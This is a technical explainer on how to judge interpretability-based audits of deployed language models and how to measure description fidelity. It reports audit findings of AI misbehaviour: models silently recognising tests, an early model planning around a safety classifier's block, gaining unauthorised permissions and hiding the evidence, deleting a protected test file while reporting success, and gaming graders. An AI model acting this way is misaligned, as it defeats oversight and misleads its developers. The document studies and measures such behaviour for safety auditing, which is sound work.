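# Acceptance criteria for interpretability-based audits of deployed AI models

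## What an interpretability-based audit is and what it can claim

An audit of an AI model is an examination that leads to a conclusion about the model, such as that it follows harmful instructions when a user phrases them in a certain way, or that it pursues no hidden objective. In most audits, the auditor sends the model prompts and scores its outputs, which include its replies and any reasoning it writes out before answering. In an interpretability-based audit, the auditor also examines what happens inside the model between the prompt and the reply. The inside of a large language model consists of far more numbers than anyone can read, so the auditor works from a simplified or compressed description that a separate tool produces. The audit's conclusions therefore depend on the quality of that description.

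Auditors examine a model's internals because its outputs can mislead. In one safety test, Anthropic checks whether its Claude models resort to blackmail when they learn that an engineer is about to shut them down and come across compromising information about that engineer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail and never wrote that it suspected a test, while a text summary of its internal state included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such a case would pass an audit of outputs, but the summary gives auditors reason to doubt that the model would behave as well in a real situation.

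In another test, of destructive actions during coding, the same method found signs 16% of the time that the model recognised the test, although the model never mentioned it. In ordinary conversations with users, the figure was below 1%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which introduced the method, advises using these percentages only to compare one test with another, because a reading of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

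### The descriptions that auditors read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Most of the descriptions below are based on these activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. Each feature's label is based on the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of the model before release, includes an example. When asked to describe an image that was not there, the model made up a description and never acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing, but a feature labeled "missing attachment" was active during that reasoning.

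A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences instead of a list of labelled features. It consists of one model that describes an activation in text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and read the NLA text at the line break. The text already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". They then edited the text to mention a mouse instead, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation at the line break. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but it is evidence that the text contained information the model used.

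Features and NLA text both concern one place in the model, while a circuit is an account of how several internal parts combine to produce an output. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The researchers drew an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. It showed that the model had computed its own answer while processing the question, and that an "ends in 91" feature from this earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result.

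The auditor can also study a simpler surrogate that stands in for part of the model. For example, a transcoder is trained to produce the same output as one feed-forward block from the same input. It uses features of which only a few are active at a time, so an analyst can trace which ones mattered. SAEs and NLAs can also be used to build surrogates, because both can reconstruct an activation. Putting the reconstructed activations back into the original model at some layer gives a proxy model, whose behaviour an auditor can compare with the original's. Fidelity is how closely the description, or the proxy model built from it, reproduces the original.

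### Building and training a natural language autoencoder

NLAs are the newest of these tools, and the findings below come from them. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under audit, the target. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

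Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer an activation through a fixed prompt that asks for a description of it and contains one placeholder token. They scale the activation by a constant and insert it in place of the placeholder's own vector. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, processes these paragraphs. A learned linear map with an offset converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

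Plain copies of the target cannot do this, because the verbalizer has never received activations from deep in the network as input and at first produces nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions typically reproduce 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, a measure called the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

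The verbalizer and the reconstructor then train to minimize the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where *h* is an activation, *z* is a text that the verbalizer samples for it, and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's estimate of *h*. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, with the negative of this squared distance as its reward, so texts that allow a better reconstruction become more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same texts by ordinary regression, with *h* as the target. A penalty keeps the verbalizer near its starting point, which helps keep its prose readable. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

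This reward does not check whether a sentence is true, and NLA text often contains confabulations, which are statements that the source text contradicts or does not support. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports them on open models. The supervised stage also affects the text. Its prompt told Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. That prompt may be part of the reason a phrase reads like a glimpse of the model's thoughts.

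The two halves might also develop a private code, producing text that allows good reconstruction but means nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the text into French before passing it to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

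### From a reading to a conclusion about the deployed system

An audit supports a conclusion about the system people use only if three conditions hold. The description the auditor reads must match the model, the conclusion must follow from that description, and the audited model must be the one in use.

Some mismatches between description and model are easy to spot by reading the prompt. For example, the NLA text for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. A false statement about why the model did something is harder to catch because there is no text to check it against.

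Even an accurate description of a model's internal activity can support the wrong conclusion. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports an episode in which a safety classifier blocked an early version of the model from writing a risky permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned a way around it. SAE features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it did so, and an auditor might well conclude that the model considered its action wrong. But the NLA text from the moment of the block presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the circumvention of a check, not as a sign that the model thought circumvention was wrong. A feature's label can also mislead auditors about its effects. In another episode, when the researchers amplified a feature for unsafe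 and risky code, the model became much less likely to keep searching for credentials it had not been given.

The audited model may not be the version in use. The same card notes that Anthropic ran its internal analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview, whose behaviour may not represent the final version. The audit tool can also be out of date, and Anthropic trained the verbalizer for these analyses from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they did not study this carefully.

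### Presence claims and absence claims

How strong each link must be depends on what the audit concludes. It may conclude that the model has some property or did something for a stated reason (a presence claim), or that the model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective (an absence claim).

An imperfect description can be good enough to suggest a presence claim, because other evidence can then confirm it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA text referred to Russian from early in the prompt, before the word "vodka" gave any plausible cue, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts with five different languages, references to the language of the eventual answer appeared well before the answer did, while references to other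 foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Those examples were direct evidence of the faulty data, so the NLA was needed only as a lead, and it did not matter that its FVE was well below 1.

Presence claims about a model's reasons or beliefs are harder to confirm because nobody can observe a belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect checks for a model's suspicion that it was being tested. They compared test transcripts with real use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The NLA readings broadly moved as expected if they tracked the suspicion, though several of the differences from the rewritten prompts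 were within noise. These results support the claim but don't establish how strong or common the suspicion is.

A partial description of a model does not by itself support a claim that something is absent. If the auditor finds no sign of a hidden objective in the description, the model may have no such objective or the description may have left it out, and the auditor cannot tell which from the description alone. A description can leave out an objective in several ways, most of which researchers have already encountered.

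An SAE's dictionary may lack the relevant feature. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify and reported success without mentioning the deletion. NLA text referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspects that its SAEs were too small to have learned one. An auditor with only those SAEs could have reported, in good faith, that the model showed no sign of reasoning about a grader.

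The auditor may also read the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the model that scores answers during training. An NLA trained just before the midpoint of the network produced text about these flaws. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through did not, although their text often mentioned the individual biases that the model had learned to exploit. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a related effect in small models trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, an NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer it was trained on.

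Sampling creates another gap. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so auditors read only a sample. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, and they detected the suspicion of being tested at a lower rate than the model stated it outright. In a hypothetical 5,000-token response where the relevant signal occupies 20 tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 82% of the time. Sampling does not fully explain the result, however, because the NLA text showed no sign of the suspicion even for tokens next to the model's explicit statements.

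Some information may never reach the text. A model with an implanted backdoor, a trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour, may be unable to describe that trigger even where other techniques can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find it. Bazzani and Mossing add that an activation can contain facts that contribute too little to reconstruction for training to reward the verbalizer for mentioning them. Such facts could still matter a great deal to an auditor.

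To claim that a model lacks a property, an auditor therefore has to show not only that the method didn't find it, but also what the description covers and how often the method finds the property in models known to have it.

### Two presence findings from Anthropic's audits

Bazzani and Mossing cite two findings as examples of what NLAs contribute to pre-release audits. Both are presence claims about what lay behind a model's behaviour, and both come from the developer's own documents.

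In one case, Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about how it was being graded during reinforcement learning, where a model receives scores for its attempts at tasks, even when nothing in the prompt mentioned grading. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, took the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's own turns in each, and converted them into text with a verbalizer. A classifier based on Claude then judged whether each text reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric. In around 5% of the sampled episodes, it found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A second classifier found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including some whose prompts did refer to grading.

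There is little evidence to corroborate the NLA readings. Anthropic says that other early experiments with this kind of pipeline give it some confidence that the readings are not merely NLA hallucinations. The system card also documents cases in which Opus 4.8 openly speculated about graders in its written reasoning, which makes silent reasoning of the same kind more plausible. The only causal evidence comes from a different model in an artificial setting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When they edited the NLA text so that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the edit to alter the activation at a single token, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change to the activation had less effect. The result was sensitive to small details and did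 not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

Anthropic calls the Opus 4.8 result preliminary and does not trust the pipeline to give precise rates. It thinks 5% could be too low, because it read so few tokens per episode. The figure could also be too high. If one flagged token is enough to count an episode, and errors are independent, a pipeline that wrongly flags one reading in a thousand would wrongly mark about 5% of episodes. Anthropic's account gives no error rate that would rule this out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the card's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That objection applies here, because a classifier based on Claude judged text from a tool of the kind that Anthropic builds out of Claude models. The rate is also an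 average over training, and Anthropic warns that it may not represent the final Opus 4.8. The finding is therefore a good reason to look for silent reasoning about graders, but only weak evidence of how common it is in the released model.

The other finding concerns one episode in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it did not have, and then removed evidence of what it had done. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the NLA text described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look innocuous.

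This claim has a firmer basis, because the model did remove evidence, and establishing that takes no NLA. The NLA adds evidence about the motive, which SAE features partly corroborate. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in a small group of such episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic takes this to indicate that the early versions were aware of acting deceptively, even where their written reasoning left the matter open. An SAE and a verbalizer are separate tools with different training, so their agreement is some added evidence. But the group appears to include the episode with the blocked permission setting, for which Anthropic's more detailed analysis stopped short of saying that the model thought its action wrong. The agreement makes it likely that the model represented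 concealment, but leaves more doubt about how the model regarded it.

Anthropic also cautions that its verbalizers may generally confabulate details, and it treats a concept as solidly supported only when the text mentions that concept consistently, especially across several tokens. It describes the rate of such actions in the early versions as very low.

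## Measuring how closely the description reproduces the model

To test whether a description matches the model, an auditor builds the proxy model and measures how much it differs from the original. This works for SAEs and NLAs, but not for a list of feature labels alone, because the labels contain no numbers to put back into the model.

### The substitution procedure

1. Choose the layer that the description covers, and the exact point within it. An SAE may cover the residual stream, which is the running vector that every layer adds to, or only the output of one attention or feed-forward block.
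2. Choose test text that played no part in training the description.
3. Run the original model on the text. Record the activation at each token and the probability that the model gives to every possible next token.
4. Convert each activation into the description and back, and compare the reconstruction with the original activation.
5. Run the proxy model on the same text: put the reconstructions in place of the activations and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
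6. Compare the proxy model's probabilities with the original's.

The fourth step takes little computation with an SAE. With an NLA that generates about 500 tokens per activation, a 1,000-token passage would require half a million generated tokens. An auditor may therefore have to replace activations at only a sample of positions. The result will probably look better than it would with full substitution, because most of the activations stay real, so the auditor should report how many positions the test replaced.

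### Squared error and variance explained

The simplest comparison is the squared error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the real activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Its size means little on its own, because the typical length of an activation can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation *h̄*. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and FVE is what remains:

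FVU = mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

FVE = 1 − FVU

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means that the description does no better than the average activation.

Squared error does not show what kind of mistake the description makes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) describes one systematic kind, called shrinkage. Many SAEs train with a penalty on the total strength of their active features, which pushes every strength below its true value. Suppose one feature should have strength 1 and the penalty equals its strength *f*. Training then minimizes (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is smallest at *f* = ½, so the SAE finds the right feature but reports it at half strength. To detect shrinkage, the paper finds the number γ for which *ĥ*/γ is closest to *h* on average. A γ of 1 means no shrinkage, and lower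 values mean the reconstructions are too short.

FVE has a more serious weakness when most of the variance lies in one direction. Some models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. As a result, according to Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, up to 99.9% of the variance can lie along a single direction, the first principal component. If *w* is that direction's share of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

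FVU = *w* × FVU(dominant direction) + (1 − *w*) × FVU(everything else)

In the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* was 0.99888. The SAE reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the variance in other directions unexplained. The total FVU was therefore about 0.00112 × 0.33 = 0.00037, which gives an FVE of 99.96%. An auditor who saw only the FVE would not know about that 33%.

The size of the problem in published SAEs depends on how their makers prepared the data. Delisle and Tan compared the FVU outside the dominant direction with the total FVU in several public collections. The typical ratio was close to 1 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen Team had removed activations of extreme length from its training data (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). In two of its models, most of these activations came from the first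 token of a sequence. When Delisle and Tan also removed such activations, about 0.8% of the total, from the test data, Qwen-Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03. Anyone reporting an FVE should therefore state which tokens it covers, whether the activations were rescaled first, and what the FVE is outside the dominant direction.

Even a carefully measured FVE counts all errors of the same size equally, although later layers may be unaffected by some and amplify others. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that SAEs of different designs with the same squared error could damage the model's predictions by different amounts. The auditor has to run the rest of the model to measure this damage.

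### Splice cost, KL divergence and top-1 agreement

A language model's loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Splice cost is the proxy model's loss minus the original's. On the test text that Delisle and Tan used, Qwen-2.5-7B had a loss of 2.510 and its proxy had a loss of 2.625, so the splice cost was 0.115. Because e^(−0.115) is about 0.89, the proxy gave the actual next token about 11% less probability than the original did, on a geometric average.

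Splice cost depends only on how well the model predicts the token that actually came next, and improvements at some tokens cancel damage at others, so the total can even be negative. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that inserting an SAE at some early layers lowered the loss of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Even an improvement is a discrepancy for an audit, because the proxy no longer behaves like the model people use.

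Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole set of probabilities. If the original gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the proxy gives it *q*(*v*), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)). It is zero if the two sets match and positive otherwise, so errors cannot cancel. Top-1 agreement, a simpler measure, is the share of positions at which both models have the same most probable token.

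The three measures can give very different results for the same error. Suppose the original gives a probability of 0.90 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.10 to one that begins a harmful answer, while the proxy gives them 0.55 and 0.45. If the test text continues with the harmful answer, the loss at this token falls by 1.50 nats, so splice cost counts the error as an improvement. Top-1 agreement counts no error, because refusal is still the most probable token. The KL divergence of 0.29 nats registers the change but does not show which tokens gained or lost probability, and a shift between two synonyms could produce the same figure.

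If the original model generated the test text by sampling from its unmodified probabilities, the expected splice cost at each token equals the KL divergence there. On such text, a clearly negative splice cost suggests sampling noise or a mistake in the test.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also use KL divergence for training. To learn features that matter for the model's predictions, they fine-tuned a few of their SAEs to reduce both the squared error and the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the proxy's. But an SAE trained this way could reach a low divergence with activations that differ from the real ones, so the auditor should also check its FVE.

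All of these measures score one token at a time against a fixed text. When the proxy generates its own reply, an early change can alter everything after it. An auditor making a claim about whole replies therefore has to have both models generate them.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

A splice cost of 0.115 nats is hard to judge in isolation, so many papers convert it into a percentage. They run the model a third time with the activations at the chosen layer set to zero, and treat the resulting loss as total failure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the formula:

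loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstructions − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A perfect description scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. If zeroing the activations in the Qwen-2.5-7B example raised the loss to 12 nats, the denominator would be 12 − 2.510 = 9.490, and the score would be 1 − 0.115/9.490, or about 98.8%.

That score looks excellent mainly because the baseline model performs so badly. Its loss of 12 nats is what a model would get by guessing at random among about 163,000 tokens. An SAE that increased the loss twice as much when spliced in would still score 97.6%. One that increased it ten times as much would score about 88%, although its proxy would give the actual next token less than a third of the original probability. The score also depends on the baseline. If zeroing raised the loss only to 8 nats, the original SAE would score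 97.9%, so differences in loss recovered between two layers or two models may reflect only how much zeroing raises the loss in each.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features (which they call latents) on 40 billion tokens' worth of GPT-4 activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered. They considered this figure uninformative because zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a very poor reconstruction can score well. Instead, they estimated how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in, and found that it would take only 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

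Loss falls slowly as training computation grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training computation. The comparison requires the losses of similar models trained with less computation, which an outside auditor will rarely have. It is also still an average over all tokens. But it gives a better sense of scale than the percentage does, and a developer could calculate it for the auditor.

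Loss recovered is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes a more compact type of SAE, reports it alongside reconstruction error, using the zero baseline. An auditor who receives such a score should ask for the three losses used to calculate it, and can then work out how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.

### What later SAE collections report

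More recent work often reports the rise in loss directly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both splice cost and FVE for SAEs trained at every layer of two Qwen3 chat models and at some layers of a third. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs for the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks generally preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs for the attention blocks. At those two sites, the results were good in the first two layers, markedly worse in the next few, and better again with depth. A figure from one layer is therefore weak evidence of how closely the description reproduces the model at another.

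The same experiments show that FVE can miss changes that matter. Raising the number of active features per token from 80 to about 160 hardly changed the average FVE, but it generally lowered the splice cost. An auditor comparing the two settings by FVE would have had little reason to choose the better one.

Delisle and Tan report splice costs for nine models under the same conditions. For each model, they trained one standard SAE and one that the dominant direction bypasses. For the second, they subtracted the part of each activation along the first principal component, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the subtracted part back before the activation re-entered the model. The table gives losses and costs in nats, along with the FVE of the standard SAEs.

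| Model | Original loss | FVE, standard SAE | Splice cost, standard SAE | Splice cost, dominant direction routed around | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 99.56% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 97.96% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 98.97% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 99.14% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 98.72% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
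| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 99.17% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 99.96% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 95.33% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 93.33% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

Ranking descriptions of different models by FVE would be a mistake. In the table, Gemma-2-9B has the lowest FVE but also the lowest splice cost, while Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest FVE and a cost in the middle of the range. FVE and loss recovered can also make a large improvement look negligible. In Qwen-2.5-7B, routing the dominant direction around the SAE cut the splice cost by 43.8%, but it raised FVE only from 99.96% to 99.98% and, on the assumed baseline of 12 nats, would raise loss recovered only from 98.8% to 99.3%.

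In the other eight models, the reduction ranged from 0.6% to 10.6%, so the method does not solve the problem in general. It also complicates the audit slightly, because the routed component contributes to the proxy's good predictions, but the auditor reads only the features, which need not account for that component. If the audit's conclusion could depend on the component, the auditor needs a separate explanation of what it does.

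These figures come from small research SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained them on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, at the middle layer of each model, with 64 active features per token. Each figure comes from a single training run and 256 test sequences. The table is good evidence of how the measures relate to one another, but not a standard that a developer's SAE should meet.

### Measuring the outcome that the audit is about

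Next-token loss covers everything a language model predicts, while an audit usually concerns something narrower. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures fidelity in terms of the outcome itself in an audit of CITransNet, a neural network that runs auctions. The main version of the network takes two bidders' valuations of five items, along with other information about the bidders and items, and outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item and the amount each bidder pays.

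The researchers trained an SAE with 512 features on a late layer, substituted its reconstructions in test auctions that they had held out, and compared the results with those of the original network. If *A* is an allocation probability and *p* a payment, with a prime for the proxy's version, the two measures are:

allocation difference = mean over auctions of the sum of |*A*′ − *A*| over all bidders and items

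payment difference = mean over auctions of the sum of |*p*′ − *p*| over both bidders

The allocation difference was 0.0030, or about 0.0003 per bidder-item pair. The payment difference was 0.0005, where each bidder values each item between 0 and 1. Someone who runs auctions can judge whether errors of that size matter, but would find it much harder to judge a figure in nats.

Kong and colleagues also report the average change in total revenue, counting increases as positive and decreases as negative. It was −0.000016, about a thirtieth the size of the payment difference. Revenue is the sum of the payments, so most of the errors must have cancelled out between bidders or between auctions. An auditor who saw only the average change in revenue would underestimate how much individual results had changed.

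Even the absolute differences can hide a problem in unusual cases. In one auction that the researchers examined closely, almost nothing sold and the revenue was about 0.00024, half the average payment difference. The error in that auction may have been far smaller than average, but we can't tell from the average.

The SAE also had an easier task than an SAE for a language model. It used up to 32 active features to reconstruct an activation of only 64 numbers, whereas the Qwen-2.5-7B SAE used 64 features for 3,584 numbers. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the size of the activation. The tiny errors in the auction network therefore don't show how accurate SAEs can be in large language models.

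The approach itself transfers well to audits. For a claim about refusals, an auditor can send the same harmful requests to the original model and the proxy, and compare the answers. In an experiment on steering models towards refusal, He et al. count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the same test would work here. The auditor should compare the answers request by request, because two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests. For a coding agent, the auditor could compare which tools each model calls and which files it changes.

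### Choosing the data, the layers and the summary

Many published fidelity figures come from tests on general text. He and colleagues tested SAEs for chat models on educational web pages, in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at 128 tokens, and Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments. A deployed assistant processes system instructions, conversations, code and tool output, often over many thousands of tokens. Its activations may differ from those in short passages of prose, so a description that works well on such passages may fail on the text the assistant processes in deployment.

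The description may also come from a different version of the model. For six of the seven models *Qwen-Scope* covers, the SAEs come from the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. McDougall and colleagues took more account of deployment by fine-tuning their existing SAEs on conversations in which the Gemma 3 chat models answered user prompts from two public datasets.

An auditor should measure fidelity on both general text and data from the intended use. Results on general text can be compared with published results, but only data from the intended use supports a claim about that use. If the audit concerns destructive actions by a coding agent, this data should consist of coding sessions, including those on which the audit bases its conclusion. A good average on other data does not show that the description was accurate on these sessions. The auditor should report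 results separately for any of them used to train the description, because they are not held-out data.

The number of layers to replace depends on the claim. If the auditor reads features at one layer, replacing that layer is enough. If the auditor traces a circuit through ten layers, the proxy should replace all ten at once. The auditor has to measure the combined splice cost directly, because errors from early layers change what later layers receive, and the combined cost may not equal the sum of the separate costs. Replacing only the output of one feed-forward block leaves the rest of the residual stream untouched, so a low splice cost there is weaker evidence than the same cost for the whole stream. Gemma Scope 2 includes descriptions that span several layers. For example, its cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models approximate the feed-forward blocks of all layers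 together.

The last choice is how to summarize the results. If splicing in the proxy raises the mean loss by 0.115 nats, the loss could have risen by 0.115 nats at every token, or by 11.5 nats at 1% of tokens and not at all elsewhere. In the second case, the proxy would give the right token about a hundred-thousandth of its original probability at the affected points. The two descriptions would differ greatly in value to an auditor, particularly if the behaviour under audit is rare.

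Reconstruction errors do concentrate in this way. Delisle and Tan separated out the 1.9% of tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B with unusually large activations. Outside the dominant direction, the standard SAE's mean squared error was 18 times as high on these tokens as on ordinary ones, so they accounted for about a quarter of that error. Routing the dominant direction around the SAE cut the error by 88% on these tokens and by 15% on ordinary ones.

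For a presence claim with independent confirmation, the mean error from splicing the description into the model, measured on relevant data, may be enough. An absence claim also needs the upper end of the error distribution, such as the error that 1% of tokens exceed and the largest error in the sample, along with the passages where these occur. The largest error in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst case, because an untested input could produce a larger one.

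High fidelity does not make a description informative, whichever summary the auditor chooses. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, and those features would reveal nothing about how the model works. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats good reconstruction with few active features as necessary but not sufficient.

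## Turning measured fidelity into a guaranteed bound

A splice cost or an agreement rate describes only the text on which the auditor measured it, and the deployed model will process other text. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proposes a certificate for SAEs that covers unseen text of the same kind. The auditor uses the proxy's performance on a sample to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss. The limit holds with a chosen probability (95% in the paper's experiments). If a limit calculated through the SAE is low, the SAE must have kept much of the information that the model uses to predict.

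### Deriving the certificate

The certificate uses the same next-token loss as splice cost, but averages it over 32-token sequences and measures it in bits. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

This loss has no maximum, because it grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero, and no sample could rule out such a token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess, giving each equal weight. For Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, every loss then lies between 1 and 17.97 bits, a range of width Δ = 16.97 bits. The adjustment also reduces how much rare failures add to the loss. If the proxy cuts a token's probability from one in 100,000 to zero, the adjusted loss at that token rises by only about 1.2 bits.

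The derivation has three steps. On any sequence, the model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over all sequences gives:

model's expected loss ≤ proxy's expected loss + reconstruction gap

The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference per sequence, so a gain on one sequence cannot cancel a loss on another.

The second step accounts for unfamiliar features. Before the test, the researchers run the SAE on separate calibration text and collect every feature that is among the 64 strongest at some point. They then restrict the proxy to this pool. On an input that needs only features from the pool, the restricted and unrestricted proxies are identical. On any other input, their losses can differ by at most Δ. If a share η of inputs needs a feature from outside the pool, the restriction can change the expected loss by at most Δη,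 so the limit becomes:

model's expected loss ≤ restricted proxy's expected loss + reconstruction gap + Δη

The third step replaces these three unknown averages with measurements on *N* held-out sequences. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, applies to independent samples of a quantity with a range of width Δ. The true average exceeds the sample average by more than Δ√(ln(1/δ)/2*N*) with a probability of at most δ. The researchers divide the permitted failure probability δ equally among the three measurements and add the margins:

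certificate = *L* + *g* + Δη + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2*N*) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2*N*)

Here *L* is the restricted proxy's measured loss, *g* is the measured gap, and η is now the measured share. Half of the first margin covers *L* and the other half covers η. The second margin covers *g* and is slightly larger than either half because it comes from a two-sided version of the inequality.

For Llama-3-8B with an SAE at layer 30, *N* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms are:

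| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Restricted proxy's loss, *L* | 6.206 |
| Reconstruction gap, *g* | 0.915 |
| Missing features, 16.97 × 0.0029 | 0.049 |
| Sampling margin for *L* and η | 0.486 |
| Sampling margin for *g* | 0.263 |
| Certificate | 7.92 |

With 95% confidence, the model's average loss on such text is at most 7.92 bits. Sampling accounts for only 0.75 bits of this, so with unlimited test data and the same measurements, the bound would fall to 7.17 bits, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call its asymptotic floor.

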